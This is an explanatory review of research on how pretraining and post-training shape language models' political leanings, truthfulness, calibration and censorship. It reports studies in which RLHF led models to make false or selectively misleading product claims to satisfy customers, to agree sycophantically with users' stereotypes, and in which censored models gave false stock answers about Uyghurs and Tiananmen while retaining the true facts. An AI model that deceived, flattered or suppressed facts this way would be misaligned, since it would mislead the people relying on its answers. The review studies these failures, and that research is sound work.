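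The choice of issues can also produce a high correlation. The models generally supported four of the policies, including more welfare and environmental protection, and opposed three others, including restrictions on migration. Suppose a model and its training text both have an average score of +0.5 (support) on four policies and −0.5 (opposition) on four others. If the model's scores vary independently of the text's within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for both, the expected correlation is still about 0.86, even though the text's scores predict only which side the model takes and not which policies it supports most.

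The pretraining datasets were also very similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon 2's stances might therefore match Olmo 3's pretraining data about as well as Falcon 2's own, which makes it hard to trace a leaning to a particular dataset. Ceron and colleagues stress that their results are correlations and don't show that changing the text would change the model.

The DPO figures need especially careful interpretation because left-leaning text in a DPO dataset pushes a model to the left only if the preferred answers lean further left than the rejected ones.

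### Adding state media to pretraining

A separate experiment did change the text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first looked for Chinese state-coordinated news in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 1.64% of its Chinese documents shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. State media can also make up a large share of the text in smaller languages, including as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text in FineWeb, another web collection, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

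Waight and colleagues then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese, with up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents. One version was trained on government-scripted news, another on other state-controlled news about similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All of them then received the same instruction tuning in English. The researchers used a language model to compare each version's answers to political questions about China with those of a version that had only the instruction tuning.

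After the model was trained on just 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages answered that it was, while the model trained on the same number of scripted articles called China a democracy.

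The instruction tuning was identical, so it can't explain these differences. The experiment shows that text learned before post-training can affect political answers afterwards. It doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial models, partly because the added documents came at the end of pretraining, where they have more influence than earlier text. A developer's post-training might also be designed to change the model's political answers, and this instruction tuning wasn't.

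### The language of the question

If a model learns political claims partly from text in one language, its answers may depend on the language of the question. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each question had been asked in. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions that weren't about China.

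The researchers also tested four commercial models on 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers about its government tended to be in its own language compared with English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. These comparisons can't separate the effect of state control from that of other differences between texts in different languages. But American companies made the models, so a bias toward the maker's country is an unlikely explanation.

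Bladon and Bent's results are more mixed. Switching from English to Chinese moved five of the seven post-trained models towards China. Qwen and Baichuan moved the other way, Qwen from +2.91 to +1.92. All seven base models moved towards China, by 0.06 to 0.81, and the average shift was not significantly larger after post-training (p = 0.66). The effect of language may already be present after pretraining, although it was small in most base models.

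The largest changes were in post-trained Mistral, whose log-odds for France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French. But the combined probability of A and B also rose, from 9% to 60%, so the two scores aren't fully comparable.

Models don't always give answers that favour the countries where people speak the language of the question. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models with prompts based on Russian disinformation. Changing the language of the prompt changed the answers, but didn't consistently shift them towards the political side associated with a model's main training language.

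### Can both explanations be right?

The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Bladon and Bent measured how strongly models prefer one country to another, while Ceron and colleagues measured whether models' positions on domestic policy match those in their training text. Post-training can also strengthen a pattern that is already weakly present in the base model. The studies also tested different models, and some of the Olmo 3 base model's stances may come from assistant-style text in its midtraining data.

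It is also not always clear which stage a leaning comes from. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's home region affects its choice of training text and languages, and its moderation policies. A link between a model's leanings and its developer's country could therefore arise in pretraining or post-training.

A useful test would be to ask the same questions about countries after every stage of Olmo 3's training, which is close to what Bladon and Bent propose as the next step. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) ran this kind of test for a non-political preference, a bias towards harmless options. The bias appeared during DPO in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model but never in the Think model, which went through the same stages with different preference data.

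Testing a model after each training stage shows when a leaning appears, but not whether it would have appeared with different pretraining text. Finding that out requires training two versions of the model on pretraining corpora that differ only in their political content, then applying two kinds of post-training separately to each version. The table shows invented results, in log-odds favouring China.

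| | Post-training set 1 | Post-training set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus with more pro-China text | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Corpus with less pro-China text | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Here, changing the corpus makes a difference of 0.6, and changing the post-training makes a difference of 2.0. If the second post-training set taught the model to stay neutral regardless of its corpus, both figures in its column might be zero. The effect of the corpus would then depend on the post-training, and neither stage would account for a fixed share of the leaning.

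In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether pretraining or fine-tuning has more influence on 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to judge a treatment differently when told its survival rate instead of its death rate. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B on both their own and each other's instruction data. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. But OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining text, and cognitive biases may not behave like political opinions.

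Even if post-training has a large effect, the leaning could still come partly from pretraining text, because that text can also influence the reward model used in post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different families of language models had different values, and that these differences persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data.

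## Does rewarding answers favour what is true or what is approved?

Rewarding a model's answers favours true claims if the score depends on accuracy, and pleasing ones if it depends on approval. Human ratings mix the two, because people generally prefer accurate answers but can't always check them. Popular misconceptions are a useful test, since a model may repeat them just because people often write them.

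### Misconceptions and larger models

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that have common false answers, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. One is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues call the second answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the training text. Larger models predict text better, so they should produce more of these falsehoods. The table shows how GPT-3's answers changed with model size.

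| Parameters | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.2% | 22.8% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 12.6% | 68.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 19.3% | 4.3% | 76.4% |
| 175 billion | 18.2% | 2.2% | 79.6% |

The benchmark counts an answer as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. Larger models gave more false answers, mostly in place of such empty answers, and gave no fewer informative true ones. The drop in empty answers can't fully explain their worse results, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which compared the probabilities of ready-made true and false answers.

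Awkward phrasing doesn't explain the errors either. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. But they didn't count how often each misconception appears in the training text, so the link to frequency is an inference. They also selected 437 of the questions by dropping those the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which exaggerates that model's failure rate. A second model family that wasn't used to choose the questions showed the same trend.

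Without any further training, instructions that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest GPT-3's share of true answers from 20% to 58%. Most of the gain came from declining to answer, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only to 21%. A person who took the test with internet access gave true answers to 94% of the questions, and 87% of the person's answers were both true and informative.

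### What human feedback did to the scores

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. InstructGPT gave true and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. The gain was only slightly smaller on questions that the benchmark's creators hadn't already tested on GPT-3. But the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. In tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

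OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar change. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but the version with RLHF did much better. For example, it rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI didn't check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the improvement could come from training on them.

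Human feedback can also lower the score. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, and SFT on the preferred answers caused most of the drop. The results may differ because Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to consider truthfulness, although they also told them to put helpfulness first when the two conflicted in training. But the studies also used different models and versions of the test, so comparing them can't show whether the instructions caused the difference.

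TruthfulQA is now a poor measure of progress. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, January 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* noted that the most capable models now often score highest, the reverse of the 2021 pattern. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the benchmark's official answers were wrong and that its questions had ended up in training data.

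The newer version has weaknesses too. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses only six surface features of the two answers, such as length and the number of negative words. It picked the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negative words helped most, because the true response to a misconception is often a denial. A model could therefore raise its score by learning to deny things more often, even if it learned nothing about the misconceptions.

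### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that treats admitting ignorance as better than being wrong. A correct answer gets +1, "I don't know" gets 0 and a false answer gets −1. They used GRPO to train Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions with this reward. For comparison, they also trained both models with a binary reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know".

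If a guess has a probability $p$ of being correct, its average reward under either scheme is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

With the binary reward, "I don't know" earns −1, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. With TruthRL it earns 0, so guessing is better only when $p$ is above 50%.

GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, once correctly, four times falsely and three times with "I don't know". The table shows the advantage of each type of answer.

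| Answer | Number in group | Advantage, binary reward | Advantage, TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 2.65 | 1.98 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | −0.38 | 0.54 |
| False | 4 | −0.38 | −0.90 |

The binary reward makes "I don't know" less probable, exactly as it does a false answer. TruthRL makes "I don't know" more probable here because the false answers outnumber the correct one. If most of the attempted answers were correct, TruthRL would also make it less probable.

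Wei and colleagues trained the models on one set of questions and tested them on four. The next table gives the average results when the models had to answer from memory.

| Model and training | Correct | False | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
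| Llama, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, SFT on correct answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers, but also more false ones than before training. SFT produced still more false answers, although all the answers in its training examples were correct. A likely reason is that every example gave an answer, so the models learned to answer whether or not they could do so correctly. TruthRL cut false answers by more than half in both models, but also lost a few correct ones. When Llama attempted an answer, it was right about 60% of the time, up from 38%.

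Raising the reward for "I don't know" makes a model give that answer more often. With a reward of −0.5, a guess is worthwhile if its chance of being right is above 25%, and with +0.5 the threshold is 75%. On the training benchmark's test questions, with relevant documents supplied, Llama answered "I don't know" 15.4% of the time with a reward of −0.5, 24.0% with 0 and 33.7% with +0.5. False answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%.

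However, the reward makes true answers more probable only where the answer key is right. If the key contained a popular misconception, the same training would make that misconception more probable.

### Rewarding satisfied customers

If the person scoring an answer can't check it, a false answer that pleases them can score higher than a true one that disappoints them. Liang, Hu and colleagues studied this in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), using models trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to the truth.

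In their main experiment, a model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature. The customer saw only the prices of three products, while the assistant also had information about their features. The researchers varied whether this information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or was missing. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that this product had the feature.

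| Information given to the assistant | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | +1.8 |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | +3.0 |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | +2.8 |

RLHF made the positive claim more probable in all three cases, whether or not it was true. Pretraining frequency can't explain the change, because the two versions of the model had the same pretraining and the relevant facts were in the prompt. The training succeeded by its own standard, since more than 80% of the answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%.

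A false claim could mean that the model had misread the information. To test this, Liang and colleagues measured the model's "belief" separately from its claim. They put the question to the model in multiple-choice form and used the probability of the first token of its response as the belief, $p$. The claim, $y$, is 1 if the assistant told the customer that the statement was true and 0 if it said the statement was false. The Bullshit Index compares the two across many cases:

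$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose a model's beliefs that four products have a feature are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that only the first two have the feature, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims instead that only the first and third have it, the index is 0.86. A model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on what it believed.

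After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than much more confused about them. However, the multiple-choice answer is also an output of the trained model, so it doesn't directly measure what the model has stored. A gap between the two formats shows that the model's answer depends on how the question is asked, but it doesn't settle the broader question of whether a model holds knowledge that it doesn't express.

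Some of the misleading answers contained no false claims. An assistant might say that a fund has historically had strong returns but leave out its high risk. This tactic, called paltering, became much more common after RLHF in the shopping test. Its estimated negative effect on the quality of customers' decisions also nearly doubled, from −0.49 to −0.89. Measuring the probability of individual claims would miss paltering, because each claim can be accurate.

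Misleading language increased much less outside the shopping test. Across 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant, paltering and three other types of misleading language each rose by roughly 8% to 10%. The shopping test gave the model an unusually strong incentive to mislead, because the customer could not check the answer.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the facts. It can arise in the same way as the false product claims, because raters may prefer answers that agree with them. Even a modest preference can have a large effect. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of comparisons, the reward formula with β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 58, which would raise its probability from 10% to about 86%.

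Li and colleagues, whose training lowered the TruthfulQA scores, also showed the models 1,152 statements that expressed stereotypes about groups of people and asked whether the models agreed. Agreement rose from under 40% before training to over 80% after either of two kinds of preference training. The researchers suggest that general preference data, especially data about helpfulness, makes models more likely to accept what users say.

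Most of the increase came during SFT, before the models trained on any comparisons. Copying the preferred answers therefore contributed more to the increase than the reward did, though people's approval had determined which answers the models copied.

The models may also have learned to say "yes". In another test from the same study, researchers asked the models whether certain actions were against human morality, and the right answer was always "yes". The share of wrong "no" answers fell from 56.8% to about 40%, which the researchers count as an ethical improvement. A general habit of saying "yes" would both improve that score and worsen the stereotype score. Researchers could separate this habit from sycophancy by having users state opposite opinions and checking whether the model's answers change with them.

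### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are correct. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to A, B, C and D with how often each was right. The base model was highly calibrated. The post-trained version was significantly less calibrated, although the two did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams.

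Rewarding correct answers can cause this even when the scoring is perfectly accurate. Suppose that on a certain type of question, answer A is correct 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model can't tell which case it faces. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 70%. If it samples its answers, it is right 58% of the time:

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

Suppose answer A is correct 70% of the time. A model is right most often if it always chooses A, so a reward for accuracy pushes A's probability towards 100%. Pretraining doesn't have this effect, because its loss is lowest when A's probability is also 70%. This may explain why post-training harmed GPT-4's calibration, but OpenAI didn't test which part of post-training was responsible.

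More recent work shows that the effect depends on the reward. Wei and colleagues sorted Llama's answers by the model's confidence. Before training with TruthRL, many answers were false even at high confidence. Training raised the model's confidence further but greatly reduced the number of confident false answers, partly because the model could now be confident in saying "I don't know". TruthRL still doesn't reward exact calibration. If a guess is right 60% of the time, always making it earns the highest average reward.

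Developers can also correct a model's confidence after training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the pretrained model to adjust the confidence scores of its post-trained version without changing that version's parameters.

### How often do models guess?

Models differ widely in how they respond when the training text can't contain an answer. Bang and colleagues asked 13 older models about invented things, including animals, medicines and bookshops. The share of replies that treated them as real ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. No text existed about any of these things, so differences in training-data frequency can't explain the range.

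Post-training is a plausible cause of these differences, but the figures alone can't confirm it. The models come from several companies and differ in size, design and pretraining text as well as post-training. There are no matching figures for the base models, which would show how much each rate changed after pretraining.

The TruthRL experiments avoid most of these problems because they start from the same model each time. The average results above show how often each version gave a false answer instead of "I don't know" when it failed to answer correctly. For Llama, this guessing rate was 78% before the extra training, 100% after training with the binary reward and 30% after TruthRL. For Qwen, the figures were 79%, 99% and 16%. Changing only the reward for "I don't know" therefore changed the guessing rate by 70 percentage points for Llama and 83 for Qwen.

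## Does post-training change what a model knows or only what it says?

Post-training can make a claim improbable by damaging the information in the model's weights or by making the model less likely to express it in a given context. Researchers can't distinguish these by asking one question, because the claim has a low probability in both cases. They therefore look for other contexts in which the model still makes the claim. If the model gives an obscure fact far more often than guessing would allow, and the prompt doesn't supply that fact, the weights must contain it. Failing to find such a context is weaker evidence that the information is gone, since an untested context might have worked.

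The experiments with implanted claims and shopping assistants used models that researchers had altered for the purpose. Models developed in China provide a more natural test of the same question. Several of them avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or misstate the facts, even though accounts of the protests are easy to find on the web outside China.

### Refusals, stock answers and false statements

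Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, wrote shorter answers and made more errors. The differences were smaller on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in ability can't fully explain them. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language of the question mattered less than where the model came from.

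*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examines DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers collected about 10,030 questions that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer that was positive about China in 97.3% of cases, and it refused to answer in the other 2.7%. These figures don't show how often R1 censors, because the researchers kept only the questions that it censored. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, and the lowest rate for any topic was 67%.

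Counting only refusals would miss most of this suppression. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek returned an error or an empty reply on 12 of 646 sensitive topics. It also reports mismatches between the model's reasoning and its final answers, especially when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or contained language that might mobilize people. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model has evidently retained it.

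### Facts the censored models could still produce

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues measured how much accurate information censored models retain in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). They wrote 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 for development and 90 for the test. For each question, they extracted facts from 20 answers by GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three answers and passed a check by another model.

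Qwen3 usually gave false answers when asked about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. One answer said the government had always been committed to protecting Uyghur traditions. But the model occasionally answered such questions truthfully, so true claims were unlikely but still possible.

A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, produced 26% of the facts when the researchers pooled ten answers to each question. After further training on general examples of honesty, it produced 73%. The examples were unrelated to the censored topics and contained none of the facts, so the model must already have stored most of what it added. Some of the gain could still come from guessing. For example, one question asks for symbols people use to remember the Tiananmen protests, and candles would be a reasonable guess for almost any memorial.

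The remaining 27% of the facts could be missing from the model or present but unexpressed. Casademunt and colleagues found no method that eliminated false answers entirely.

The censored models could also recognize many of their own errors. When the researchers presented a model's answers as another model's work and asked whether they were accurate, it judged them nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. The information the models used to make these judgments had not prevented them from giving false answers.

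The results for R1 are similar. Naseh and colleagues got full answers to about 98% of the censored questions without retraining the model. They compared these answers with those from R1-1776, a version that the company Perplexity had retrained to discuss censored topics. GPT-4.1 judged the original model's answers more accurate in 58% of comparisons. This doesn't establish that the answers were correct, but it suggests that R1 had much of the relevant information before Perplexity retrained it.

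### At which stage does the censorship enter?

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found that the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 differed most on topics sensitive in China. A comparison with Llama 2 showed no such pattern. This is indirect evidence that post-training introduced Qwen2.5's censorship, but it can't show what the developers intended.

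Chinese authorities also have an interest in post-training. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods can serve censors, describes official guidelines and sets of questions for models to refuse. About half of the questions concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Installing such behaviour takes very little data. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on math and science tests barely changed. So few examples probably changed how the model responded rather than erasing what it had learned about Taiwan, although the researchers didn't test this. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects, and the model sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions.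 The experiment shows that fine-tuning on a few censored answers can make a model censor, but not that DeepSeek used this method.

Comparisons between DeepSeek's own models don't show whether R1's censorship came from earlier training or from alignment, and Naseh and colleagues leave the question open. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of the questions that R1 censored. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers censored 0.3% or less. The researchers had chosen these questions because R1 censored them, so some drop was inevitable in any other model. Pretraining could also contribute to the censorship, as the experiment with state-scripted news suggests.

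Censorship also differs between developers. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 current models to write social media posts. Most of the Chinese models promoted factual claims critical of China 55 to 78 percentage points less often than comparable harmless claims. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was the exception.

### How much do models store but fail to recall?

Models also fail to express facts that nobody has reason to censor. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group.

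They tested whether a model had stored (or "encoded") a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. The model had to continue the text in one task and answer a question placed after it in the other. They tested whether the model could recall the fact by asking it four questions without the text, two for the bassist and two for the band, in different wordings.

The model responded eight times to each question $q$. Its grade was

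$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct responses and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. A fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the Wikipedia text. It counts as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four questions without it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without reasoning first. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but it helped with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts they had encoded.

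The definitions create part of the gap, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to have encoded 99% of the facts but to know only 66%. Real results are not independent, however, and GPT-5 also fell short on each type of question separately. It recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked for the item that came later in the Wikipedia text (here, the bassist) and 74% when asked for the earlier one (the band).

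That second figure reflects models' difficulty in reversing facts. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the others. The models could therefore often recognize a connection they failed to produce unaided.

The study shows a gap between what the models store and what they express, but it does not show that post-training hid the facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had already gone through post-training, and the researchers had no base versions to compare them with. Post-training could widen or narrow the gap. Yang, Zang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on factual questions can narrow it.

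### What the gap means for frequency

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The table shows the results for Gemini-3-Pro without reasoning. The last row is the product of the first two.

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled, if encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% |
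| Encoded and recalled | 59.8% | 84.2% |

The model scored about 24 percentage points lower on the obscure facts. If it had recalled them as readily as the popular ones, without storing any more of them, its score on them (bottom left) would have been 79.9%, closing 20 of the 24 points. If it had stored them as well as the popular ones but recalled them no better, the score would have been 63.0%. The model therefore did worse on obscure facts mostly because it had more trouble recalling the ones it had stored.

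Accuracy can thus rise with frequency for two reasons. Repetition helps a model store a fact, and it also seems to increase the number of contexts in which the model can produce it. The second effect makes sense because a popular fact tends to appear in more wordings and next to more subjects than an obscure one. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that the training text lacked the fact, and later training or a few sentences of reasoning may be enough for the model to produce it.

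In Gemini-3-Pro, reasoning reduced the gap in recall between popular and obscure facts from 21.4 to 12.5 points, with no change in the training documents.

Page views are only a rough stand-in for frequency, which limits how far this result extends. Even an obscure Wikipedia page may be well represented in training data compared with a fact that appears once on a personal website. Small models also fail to store many facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. Older results linking accuracy to document counts may therefore reflect missing knowledge more than results from current models would.

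### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can also worsen a model's answers to questions it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They first sorted questions by how well the model already knew the answers. To do this, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set recorded its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

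A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was correct with all ten sets, "maybe known" if that answer was correct with only some of them, "weakly known" if it was never correct but a sampled answer sometimes was, and "unknown" if no answer was ever correct. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers from one category at a time. They compared stopping early, when accuracy on separate questions peaked, with continuing until the model had learned every training example.

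| Facts used in training | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, full training | Highly known test facts, early stop | Highly known test facts, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Full training on unknown facts made the model fail on almost half of the facts it had reliably given before, even though every answer in its training data was correct.

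In experiments that mixed known and unknown facts, the model learned the unknown ones much more slowly, even though the SFT update is largest when the target is improbable. The likely reason is that a single adjustment, such as learning to reply with a short answer, helps with thousands of known facts at once, whereas each unknown fact needs its own change.

Test accuracy followed a nearly straight line:

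$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of all training examples that are known facts the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the fraction that are unknown facts it has learned to answer. If half the examples are unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% once it has learned everything. Stopping training early avoided most of the loss in accuracy.

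*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly harmed what it had learned about others in pretraining, while it learned the new facts slowly. Mixing some of the old facts into the new data only partly helped.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Accuracy did not fall this way when they left out the unknown facts.

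Kaplan and colleagues tested the theory that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess. They invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly, and both were equally unfamiliar, so a general habit of guessing should have done similar harm in each case. But a million realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes never reduced it by more than 4.

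The new facts therefore interfered mainly with facts about similar names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raised the probability of Greece for real cities such as Milan. Ren and Sutherland described the same spillover between similar contexts in their analysis of fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues largely prevented the damage by adding a KL penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy. The drop in recall of old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. They acknowledge that some of the original drop may have been a failure to recall facts that were still in the weights.

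### Does post-training only teach style?

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known version of this view. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant, and *LIMA* used 1,000.

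Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the idea more precise. They define the complexity of a task $T$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of $\delta$ on it. If the program can use a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

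A program's length includes any examples or extra weights it needs, but not the model itself. The hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes many difficult tasks achievable with a short program. In the experiments, 151 kilobytes could be enough for strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best results typically took megabytes or gigabytes with a base model, but far less after post-training.

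These results support the view that most of the ability comes from pretraining. Post-training can still change a model's answers substantially, because a small amount of information can reverse an answer. The 30 censored answers about Taiwan would fit into a few dozen kilobytes of text, yet they changed nearly every response on the subject.

The part of the hypothesis about knowledge describes ordinary post-training fairly well, but post-training can also teach a model new claims. Fine-tuning taught Kaplan's model about 95% of the unfamiliar facts, and training on synthetic documents can implant false claims. The part about format doesn't fit the evidence, because saying that the Chinese government protects Uyghur traditions differs in content, not only in style, from saying that it restricts them. The true claim is still somewhere in the weights, but that makes little difference to anyone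 who wants to know what a chatbot will assert.

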